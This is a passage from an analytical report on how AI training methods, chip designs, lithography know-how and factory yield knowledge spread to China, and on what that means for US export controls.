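OpenAI's o1 provides the clearest timeline. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 but didn't explain how it had taught the model to reason at length before answering, and it hid the raw reasoning from users. Within about two months, the Shanghai Jiao Tong group was training on o1's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published a method for training the same kind of model. The secret had lasted four months after o1's release. OpenAI had probably kept it for longer than that before the release, since press reports described a reasoning project at the company in November 2023.

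Secrets may be easier to keep before a model is released. Once customers can use the model, competitors know that something works and roughly what it does, so they know where to look even if they never see a document. A method that only makes training cheaper leaves fewer clues in the product and might stay secret for longer.

Anthropic evidently thinks it still has secrets. When the evaluation group METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the details could help competitors move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company might overrate its own secrets, but it is unlikely to hide what every competitor already knows.

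A less direct measure is how long others take to match a model's performance. Open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Their developers may have learned the leaders' methods, found different ones or distilled the leaders' models. Whichever they did, secret methods rarely kept the leaders ahead for much more than a year.

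### Catching up or pulling ahead

Better training methods can help a country with few chips catch up, but they can also multiply the advantage of a country with many.

Suppose that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, which 29,000 H100s can perform in 100 days. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, reaching the same capability in the same time will take about 4,800 H100s next year and 800 the year after. Export controls can't keep 800 chips from a determined state.

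A new training method can widen the lead of the laboratory with more chips, even if both laboratories use it, because some methods work better at larger scale, as the transformer did. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times. Suppose that one country's best laboratory trains on 300,000 chips and its rival's on 100,000. If a new method quadruples the efficiency of the larger cluster and doubles that of the smaller, the laboratories have the equivalent of 1.2 million and 200,000 chips, and the lead grows from threefold to sixfold.

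Kimi K3 seems to be catching up with Fable 5. DW reports that it rivals Fable 5 on key benchmarks with far less computing power, but that would be less impressive if Kimi K3 had help from Fable 5's answers.

How fast methods leak affects how far a leader can pull ahead. A leader might have three times its rival's chips, about the ratio in CSIS's projection for the United States and China, and improve its methods sixfold a year. If nothing leaks, the rival progresses at 61% of the leader's speed. After two years, the leader's methods are 36 times as efficient as at the start and the rival's about 9 times, so the threefold lead in chips becomes a twelvefold lead overall. If every method leaks after four months, the rival is never more than four months behind on methods, and the overall lead stays at about 5.5-fold.

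If the leader's methods improve sixfold a year, a twelvefold lead equals about 17 months of progress, and a 5.5-fold lead about 11. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so reality looks more like the leaky case, or leakier still. Smuggled and rented chips would also narrow the gap, and benchmarks may overstate the ability of models that learned from a rival's answers. But if methods do leak this quickly, chip controls set China back less than its shortage of research compute would suggest, because Chinese laboratories receive many of the results of experiments they lacked the compute to run.

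## Chip designs: easy to take, hard to use without a factory

An engineer can carry a chip design out of the building, just as they can a training method. A design has four main parts. The architecture specifies the number and type of units on the chip and how data moves between them. The circuit description is computer code that specifies what each unit does at every tick of the chip's clock. Engineers derive the third part, the layout, from that code. The fourth part is the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions the finished chip can run.

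A thief could adapt the architecture and the circuit description to almost any modern factory, and the software to any chip with a similar architecture. But the layout fits only the process its designers drew it for. Each factory gives its customers a process design kit, which contains thousands of rules on the width and spacing of wires, models of how the factory's transistors behave, and a library of small ready-made circuits. Because SMIC exposes its densest layers several times, its rules forbid shapes that it cannot divide between masks. Timing also changes. At 2 billion clock ticks per second, a signal has half a billionth of a second to cross its circuit. If slower transistors make it late, engineers have to lower the clock speed or redesign that part of the chip.

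A stolen design may also be too large to make as a single die at SMIC. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million. An 800 mm² die designed for TSMC's process would therefore grow to nearly 1,600 mm² at SMIC, and nobody can print a single die much larger than 850 mm². The thief would have to split the design in two and work out how to connect the halves.

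### What thieves have taken

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, mostly took the parts that a rival could adapt. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered the architecture of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During this time he discussed becoming technology chief of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

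Ding was convicted in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In the ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions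 five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

No chip or supercomputer is publicly known to have been built from Ding's files or from two larger leaks. In March 2020 AMD said that someone had obtained test files for some of its graphics chips and posted some of them online, but that the files were not core to its competitiveness. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, which confirmed that it had lost proprietary information.

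A stolen design is more useful to a company that already makes the same kind of product. Guy Galanti, a manager at an Arizona firm that rebuilds chip-testing machines, pleaded guilty in 2026 to conspiring to steal one of the firm's new designs. His partner ran a competing company in Taiwan and wanted to recreate it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

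### What Chinese designers can do without theft

Huawei's Ascend line suggests that China needs stolen designs less than it once did. In September 2026 Huawei moved up the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter, according to *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Huawei plans to release the 970 in 2028 and says that each generation will double the computing power of the last. Chinese AI developers are also designing their own chips (Li, 2026, *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*).

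Very little of the promised doubling can come from smaller transistors. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to use the same SMIC process as the current 950, and the 970 to use one that is only about 20% denser, so Huawei has to put more silicon into each package. Its longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack two layers of circuits. Huawei reports that partial stacking raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54%. A large AI chip is much hotter and harder to stack. The first Ascend with LogicFolding is not due until 2030, about two years after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser circuits.

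Huawei is strongest at linking chips. Its new systems connect up to 8,192 chips on one fast network, whereas Nvidia's connect 72. The numbers are not directly comparable, because any two chips in Nvidia's system can communicate at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's have to share connections. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this sharing slows communication.

### How much of the gap is design

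The table compares Huawei's current chips with Nvidia's H100 (from 2022) and B300. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. AI chips work faster on less precise numbers, so the 4-bit figures are higher than the 8-bit ones.

| | Ascend 950PR card | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit petaflops | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4-bit petaflops | 1.6 | 2 | Not supported | 13.5 |
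| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 1.4 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Power, watts | 600 | – | 700 | About 1,100 |

The Ascend 950DT has half the H100's 8-bit speed and slightly more memory bandwidth. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT at 4 bits but has only twice the bandwidth, so the 950DT does relatively better when a model is writing its answer, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth. The 950PR card draws 600 watts, according to the market research firm TrendForce, so the B300 does nearly five times as many 4-bit calculations per watt as the 950PR.

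Silicon area and transistor density explain a factor of roughly 2.6 in the 6.75-fold gap. The B300 has about 2.1 times as much processor silicon as the 950, and TSMC fits perhaps 1.25 times as many transistors into each square millimetre. Another factor of 1.5 arises because Nvidia made the B300 three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while Huawei made the 950 only twice as fast. The remaining factor of about 1.7 covers everything else, including circuit design, clock speed and power. Manufacturing explains some of that too, since transistors made with a less advanced process use more energy.

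Manufacturing limits probably determined how much silicon Huawei put in the 950. Its previous chip, the 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of 137 mm² phone chips worked, the same defect density would leave about 18% of 665 mm² dies usable and 35% of 400 mm² dies. If Epoch AI is right, manufacturing accounts for at least half of the gap (in multiplicative terms), and better designs would not close that part.

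Epoch AI expects the gap in performance per chip between Nvidia and Huawei to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. That figure seems to compare Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. If the Ascend 960DT arrived on the new schedule with twice the 950's performance, the gap would shrink to just under ninefold, but Huawei would still have to find a factory to make the chip in quantity.

### Fifteen designers and one factory

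In July 2026, 15 Chinese chipmakers were competing for SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) called this limited capacity a more immediate constraint than design capability. Huawei had secured 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity for the year and Cambricon, another AI chip designer, had secured 11%, according to 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%*. That left the other 13 an average of at most 3.5% each.

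Huawei's consumer chief, Yu Chengdong, has admitted that China's advanced factories cannot supply both the company's phones and its AI chips, according to 金角财经 (2026), in *华为AI芯片，不够卖了*. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If designs were the scarce input, 15 companies with their own designs would have relieved the shortage, but they have instead added to the demand for factory capacity.

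A new American rule will probably lengthen it further. TSMC and other foreign factories could previously make chips at 16 nm and below for Chinese designers without a licence, as long as the factory or an approved packaging firm certified that each chip had at most 30 billion transistors. The rule ended this exemption on 19 November 2026 for designers headquartered in mainland China and several other places, as the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) explains. TSMC has reportedly paused the affected orders unless the customer gets an American licence. Shares in the AI chip designer Enflame fell 20% that day.

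Designers can ask the US government to rule in advance that a chip is not controlled. Those whose requests are refused will have to move production to a Chinese factory and redraw their layouts for its process. The rule covers many chips for phones, cars and optical networks, so some of the companies queuing for Chinese factories will have nothing to do with AI.

### Design software

Redrawing a layout requires design software, which is partly a file and partly a service. A pirated copy can run for years if someone disables its licence check, but it will not receive corrections or support for new processes. The software supplier and the factory spend months testing each new process together, and the factory keeps revising its design kit as its engineers learn what goes wrong in production.

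In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three main suppliers of chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Germany's Siemens, that they needed licences to sell it to China. It withdrew the requirement within six weeks as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its limits on rare earth exports. The requirement ended too soon to show what a lasting ban would do, because designers could keep using the copies they had. Existing controls had also failed to stop some sales. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling its tools to a Chinese military university that was under export restrictions.

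A long ban on American design software would do the most harm at a factory whose process changed quickly. SMIC's process changes slowly because it lacks EUV machines, so an old copy of the software stays useful for longer. SMIC can also give its design kit to any Chinese supplier that wants to write a replacement. Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nm and above, and Empyrean, the best-known Chinese supplier, is strongest in analogue circuits and display panels. Neither has shown that it can replace the American tools for every step of designing a large AI chip, so a ban would still have some effect. But each ban gives Chinese designers another reason to try domestic tools.

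### CUDA and the cost of switching

One of Nvidia's software advantages is CUDA, the programming tools and libraries that developers have used since 2007 to write code for its chips. Anyone can download CUDA for free, so a thief would gain little. Its strength comes from the code other people have written with it, the bugs they have found, and the habits of engineers who have never used anything else.

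Good software can matter as much as good hardware. In measurements cited by Epoch AI, changing only the program that served a model on one Nvidia system raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones mainly to run the finished models.

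Export controls are weakening this barrier, because a company that cannot rely on buying Nvidia chips eventually has to rewrite its code. DeepSeek has released libraries that let developers use the same commands on Nvidia and Ascend hardware. Huawei has published CANN's source code and gave up some space on the 950 chip to support CUDA's style of programming. Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China's data centres was helping competitors gain customers and developers, according to 金角财经. By its own count, Huawei still has only 5,270 monthly active developers on its AI chips.

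### Whether designs still work as a lever

Keeping designs secret now does little to limit how much compute China has. By the estimate above, a perfect copy of Nvidia's architecture might make an Ascend between 1.7 and 2.6 times as fast on SMIC's existing process, which would add about as much compute as doubling the output of Ascend chips. But this is an upper limit on the benefit of copying, because SMIC's transistors would prevent part of the gain, and Chinese engineers can achieve much of the rest themselves by reading published papers and testing chips they have bought.

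Restricting whose designs a factory may make is more effective. The November rule does not stop Chinese companies from designing chips, and it works only because the best factories are outside China and obey American law. Under the controls, a design matters mainly because it identifies the customer. If SMIC could make chips as dense as TSMC's and in the same quantity, the rule would lose most of its effect on AI. Stolen designs would also become more valuable, because China would have a factory able to make full use of them.

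## Lithography machines: what China has reproduced and what it has not

SMIC cannot make chips as dense as TSMC's mainly because it has no EUV machines. Researchers have published work on the basic method behind these machines for decades. Chinese engineers have studied that work, taken apart older machines and recruited some former ASML staff. Their progress is a good measure of how much engineers can achieve with this knowledge but without ASML's suppliers and equipment.

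### Why wavelength matters

The finest patterns on a chip are rows of parallel lines. Half the distance from one line to the next is called the half-pitch, and a simple formula gives the smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion machines use water to raise it to 1.35. The factor k₁ reflects everything else a factory does to sharpen the image, such as adjusting the shapes on the mask. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a good result in practice.

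With k₁ at 0.3, an immersion DUV machine can print a half-pitch of about 43 nm (0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35). A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 14 times shorter, so it can print about 12 nm (0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33). ASML's newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55 and can print about 7 nm.

A node's name does not match its half-pitch. The tightest wires have a half-pitch of roughly 45 nm at the 28 nm node and 20 nm at TSMC's 7 nm node. An immersion machine can therefore print the wires of a 28 nm chip with a single exposure, but not those of a 7 nm chip.

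Multipatterning gets around this limit. In one common form, engineers print lines at a half-pitch of 43 nm, coat their sides with a thin film, and remove the lines. Each line leaves two walls of film, which halves the half-pitch to about 21 nm. A second round brings it to about 11 nm. Further exposures cut the walls into separate pieces. According to TrendForce, the Chinese toolmaker SiCarrier obtained a patent in late 2023 for making 5 nm-class chips without EUV by using two such rounds.

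Each round of multipatterning adds deposition and etching steps, and each cut needs its own mask. Every exposure also has to line up with the previous ones. ASML's best immersion machines align exposures to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, but even small alignment errors cause defects, so multipatterning lowers yield. A layer that needs four exposures also takes four times as long in the lithography machine.

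### Inside an EUV machine

No lamp can produce 13.5 nm light, and neither can a laser directly, as ASML's *Our business strategy* explains. The machine makes it from molten tin:

1. **Droplets.** A generator shoots tiny drops of tin through a vacuum chamber, 60,000 of them per second in ASML's latest commercial machines.
2. **Laser.** A powerful carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet. Flattening the droplet just beforehand increases the amount of light it gives off.
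3. **Plasma.** The tin turns into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and emits a burst of EUV light.
4. **Mirrors.** Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. The mirrors direct it onto the mask, which is also reflective, and then shrink the pattern onto the wafer.
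5. **Stage.** A moving table carries the wafer under the light. ASML's machines process about 220 wafers an hour, according to TrendForce, which leaves 16 seconds for roughly 100 exposures on each one. The table has to be in the right place to within a few nanometres every time.

The mirrors are probably the hardest part to copy. Each has more than 100 precisely made layers, and the German company Zeiss needs months to produce one. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so about 2% is left after 11 reflections (0.7^11). If a copier's mirrors reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left, and the machine would need more than twice as much light to work at the same speed. Someone who stole the drawings would still lack the polishing and measuring equipment needed to make mirrors this good.

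The light source is difficult because a factory needs a lot of EUV light, all day, without tin splashing onto the mirrors. Making the light in a laboratory is fairly easy. By 2010, ASML had already chosen a design that fires lasers at tin, and its machine that year produced 1 watt. The company spent the next eight years making that design powerful and reliable. In 2018 it reached 250 watts, enough for volume production at 125 wafers an hour.

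ASML buys about 80% of its parts from suppliers, and it has ownership stakes in or exclusive agreements with the most important ones. Low and colleagues report that the Zeiss subsidiary that makes EUV optics works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of the subsidiary. ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, in 2013. Other core suppliers have agreed by contract not to sell EUV components to anyone else.

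The software, which has millions of lines of code, is the easiest part to steal. But much of it controls particular mirrors, motors and sensors, and would be of little use with different ones.

### What thieves have taken from ASML

The best-documented theft involved software that adjusts the patterns on masks and can run on ordinary computers. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 over trade secrets that a former engineer from China was accused of stealing. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with Chinese government support, according to court documents cited in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025).

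Low and colleagues report that Chinese hackers have also broken into ASML and related institutions several times, and that another former employee took secrets to China. ASML said the employee's theft was probably not "material to its business". ASML has reasons to reassure its shareholders, but no lithography machine is publicly known to have resulted from any of these thefts. Tom's Hardware mentions reports of a Chinese prototype built around an intercepted Cymer light source, but the prototype has not produced any chips.

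Stolen files may have helped in ways that outsiders cannot see, but specialists have tended to consider skilled people more important. In a 2021 survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seven semiconductor experts rated skilled staff as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. They gave it about as much weight as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. The survey was small, but recruitment by China's largest known EUV project is consistent with their view.

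### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team that included former ASML engineers had completed a working EUV prototype early that year in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Most of this comes from two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, though other sources confirmed some details.

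The project recruited recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff, who knew a great deal and had fewer professional constraints. One engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, and found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. Chinese recruitment programmes for semiconductor experts offered bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

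ASML can do little to stop this kind of recruitment. It limits which employees can see EUV information, but European privacy laws restrict its ability to track former employees, and it has trouble enforcing confidentiality agreements abroad.

The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. It also used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. To learn what drawings leave out, the project has about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus when they succeed.

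The prototype is crude and fills nearly a whole factory floor, while an ASML machine is about the size of a school bus. The team tried and failed to match ASML's size, then made the machine larger to increase its power. Its main weakness is its optics, which still need a lot of work, although a state institute in Changchun has managed to direct EUV light through them.

The prototype is therefore good evidence that recruited engineers can carry much of the necessary know-how across borders, but much weaker evidence that China can make EUV machines in quantity. Each further machine built this way would need more salvaged parts, and China would have to replace those parts with its own before it could equip a factory.

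### What Chinese companies have shown since

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated an EUV light source that produces more than 15 watts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, 90% of the light source's components are Chinese, and the company expects to bring it to market in three to five years.

| Light source | Power, watts | Status |
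|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2010 | 1 | Prototype machine for customers |
| ASML, 2018 | 250 | Volume production |
| ASML, 2026 | 600 | Strongest source in industrial use |
| ASML, 2025 demonstration | 1,000 | Not yet on sale |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | About 100 | Research |
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | Over 15 | Prototype |

*ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) puts ASML's strongest industrial source at 600 watts, 40 times the power of Langdao's 15-watt source. With 15 watts, a machine otherwise as good as ASML's 2018 model would process seven or eight wafers an hour. The Harbin group uses a different method, in which an electrical discharge helps create the plasma. A third team, led by former ASML light-source specialist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%, according to Tom's Hardware.

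Korean specialists were unimpressed by Langdao's announcement. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suggested China might publicise prototypes to persuade the United States and its allies that export restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects need results to show. These motives are good reasons not to treat a demonstration as a product, though they don't make the 15-watt figure false.

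China has made more progress with immersion DUV. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). Aishengna was founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan in capital. It has absorbed teams from two older developers: Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which has worked on DUV since 2002, and Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked company whose machine SMIC began testing in 2025.

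Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, whereas ASML supplies roughly 130 immersion machines a year, so "mass production" overstates what Aishengna is doing. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. But The Straits Times had reported the day before that deliveries were expected later in the year, and Tom's Hardware later described the first machines as still due. DIGITIMES may therefore have mistaken planned machines for completed ones.

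The Aishengna machine reportedly suits the 28 nm node in a single exposure and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. The company has not published the machine's speed or alignment accuracy, which would determine whether it could make 7 nm chips at a useful yield. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said making "a handful of immersion DUV tools" was different from making ones fit for high-volume manufacturing. Many critical components still come from Japan, and delays there have held output to about five machines this year. Japan therefore has some control over how quickly Aishengna can expand.

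In November SMEE displayed new machines and claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking systems were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). Such percentages can mislead because the remaining components may include the lens. The most advanced machine SMEE was known to be offering in mid-2026 was a dry DUV model for the 90 nm node, and Low and colleagues found no sign of commercial sales. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a domestic lithography machine in its factory.

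Since the end of 2025, Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, which gives them more reason to try domestic lithography tools. In 2025 Chinese suppliers provided more than 40% of etching and deposition tools but only 18% of lithography tools, most of them for older chips and packaging.

### How long the rest might take

Low and colleagues forecast when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial use, a much stricter test than printing one working chip. They measure how long ASML and its customers took to get from one stage of development to a later one, then add that time to the date China reached the earlier stage.

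| Goal | Interval in the industry's record | Chinese starting date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm | 27 to 30 years from early DUV machines to 7 nm production | 2002 or 2011 | 2032 to 2038 |
| DUV for 7 nm | 8 to 11 years from a machine of 2007 quality | 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 23 years from an industry consortium to 5 nm production | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm | 12 to 14 years from a demonstration machine | 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

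From these ranges, the paper takes the mid-2030s as the starting estimate for any DUV forecast and the late 2030s for EUV. It then lists reasons the dates could be earlier or later.

Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a faster forecast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2026. He thought China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He guessed it might be able to make around 100 a year by then, though he called this "a shot in the dark". He also expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many.

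The two forecasts for EUV are closer than they look. Patel said ASML took another five to seven years to go from a working laboratory machine to mass production in a factory. Adding this to 2030 gives 2035 to 2037, only about two years earlier than the forecast that Low and colleagues base on the Shenzhen prototype. The DUV forecasts differ more, although a fully domestic DUV machine may not be good enough for 7 nm.

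The investment bank UBS agrees with Patel on DUV and with Low and colleagues on EUV. According to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026), UBS expects Chinese immersion machines to reach volume production within two to five years but thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade. It compares China's current abilities with ASML's in about 2004.

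ASML's record is probably a better guide to how long China will need for EUV than for DUV. ASML's customers did not ask for a 7 nm DUV machine in 2008, because they were still making much larger features and moved to a new node only about every two years. Part of the time between ASML's early immersion machines and 7 nm production therefore reflects the industry's schedule rather than engineering difficulty. A Chinese company can aim for 7 nm straight away. The delay in EUV mostly reflects engineering difficulty. Customers were waiting for the machine, and Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML to keep the work going, but ASML could not yet make it powerful enough.

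ASML's timeline might also be optimistic for a newcomer, because a base rate taken from ASML alone leaves out the companies that failed. Nikon and Canon had decades of experience in lithography, but neither finished a commercial EUV machine.

The projected date also depends on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype is compared with. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, but it sent demonstration machines to customers from 2006 and a fuller prototype in 2010. TSMC began 5 nm production with EUV in 2020. At the same pace, China would reach that stage in 2044 if the Shenzhen machine of 2025 is like ASML's of 2001, or in 2035 if it is like the 2010 machine. Low and colleagues compare it with the machines of 2006 to 2008, but even that may overrate it, since it depends on salvaged parts.

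Knowing that the method works saves time. Chinese engineers can skip liquid xenon, which ASML tried before it settled on tin. China also has plenty of money, including a state fund with about $48 billion for chips, and its chipmakers could want more than 100 EUV machines a year. AI may speed up design. ASML says neural networks could cut one simulation of its light source from 24 hours to seconds. But ASML can use the same tools, and Chinese engineers would still have to make and test the mirrors.

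China's lack of suppliers is the main reason to expect delay. Before ASML began work on EUV, Zeiss was already a world leader in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university laboratories and have little experience of commercial production. Even for the two main types of DUV, Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist (the light-sensitive coating on a wafer) used in the country, and they have barely begun research on EUV photoresist. A single missing component can hold up the whole machine, so China would need dozens of specialised industries to improve together.

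ASML also relied on customers who could tell it what was wrong with its machines. SMIC has less experience than TSMC and may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer. Export controls on other advanced tools make this even harder.

China could avoid some of these problems with a different design. A group at Tsinghua University wants to produce EUV light using a particle accelerator with a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and supply that light to machines inside a factory. This might solve the power problem, but the factory would still need the mirrors, stages and photoresist.

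The start of DUV production in July 2026 does not change the forecast much. If Aishengna's machine matches the 2008 ASML model to which the Financial Times compared its predecessor, advancing from there at the industry's pace would still take until 2033 to 2036. Chinese industry leaders seem to expect only slightly faster progress. In 2026 a group of prominent academics and executives proposed a trial 7 nm production line with entirely Chinese equipment as a goal for the five-year plan that ends in 2030. Commercial use would come later, so the early 2030s seem a reasonable central estimate for DUV. For EUV, the late 2030s still seem about right.

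### The machines China already owns

For now, China's advanced chips depend on machines that ASML has already delivered. All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm capacity uses ASML's DUV machines, according to Patel. China built a large fleet through heavy imports from 2021 to 2024, but the fleet is now growing more slowly. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 14% in the second quarter of 2026.

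If a 7 nm wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and one of these machines averages 150 wafers an hour after allowing for stoppages, the machine can make 108,000 exposures in a 30-day month, enough for roughly 2,200 finished wafers. Twenty such machines would support more than 40,000 wafers a month. Twenty Aishengna machines running at a third of the speed would support about 14,000, if they could align the exposures well enough. China's existing fleet therefore provides more capacity than the machines Aishengna plans to build over several years, and new export bans cannot remove it.

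A ban on servicing could degrade the ASML machines China already has. ASML's engineers maintain customers' machines around the clock, and specialists help when the first team cannot diagnose a fault. Parts also wear out. For example, factories must regularly replace a chamber in the laser that produces DUV light. The MATCH Act would ban both new sales and servicing for SMIC and other leading Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have been preparing for this by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market.

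The factories could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running, but they would lose the wafers that the stripped machines would have made. Nobody outside the factories knows how many spare parts they have stored, so estimates of how long the fleet would last without ASML are largely guesswork. The graduates in Shenzhen who take apart and rebuild lithography components are learning to repair them as well as copy them, so a servicing ban would probably do less damage now than before that work began.

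## Factory yield and memory: where recipes leak but output lags

Even if SMIC keeps its ASML machines running, the number of chips it can sell depends on yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. AI chips are unusually large, and for large chips a change in yield can change a factory's output tenfold with the same equipment. Yield depends heavily on experience, which rivals have tried hard to obtain, both legally and illegally.

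### Why large chips fail more often

A stray particle or a badly formed wire can ruin a chip. If defects land on the wafer at random, a chip of area *A* on a wafer with *D* defects per square centimetre has *A* × *D* defects on average. The Poisson distribution, a formula for counting independent random events, gives the chance that it has none:

yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

Suppose an AI chip measures 6 cm², so that about 90 fit on a standard 300 mm wafer. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average chip has 0.6 defects, and about 49 of the 90 have none. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the average chip has 3 and only four or five chips have none, so a fivefold increase in defects cuts the output of defect-free chips about elevenfold.

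| Defects per cm² | Share of 1.4 cm² phone chips with no defect | 6 cm² AI chips per wafer with no defect | 6 cm² AI chips per wafer with at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 49 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 27 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 or 5 | 18 |

These figures are illustrative, because chipmakers rarely publish their defect densities. The last column accounts for the common practice of switching off faulty parts of a chip and selling it anyway, which works because an AI chip contains many copies of the same processing unit. Nvidia designed the H100 with 144 such units and sells the main version with 132 of them working. Real defects tend to cluster, so more chips are free of defects than the formula predicts.

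Splitting a chip into two dies also helps. A wafer holds about 180 dies of 3 cm², and at 0.5 defects per cm², about 40 of them work. That is enough for 20 two-die chips if the factory tests the dies before joining them.

### How factories improve their yield

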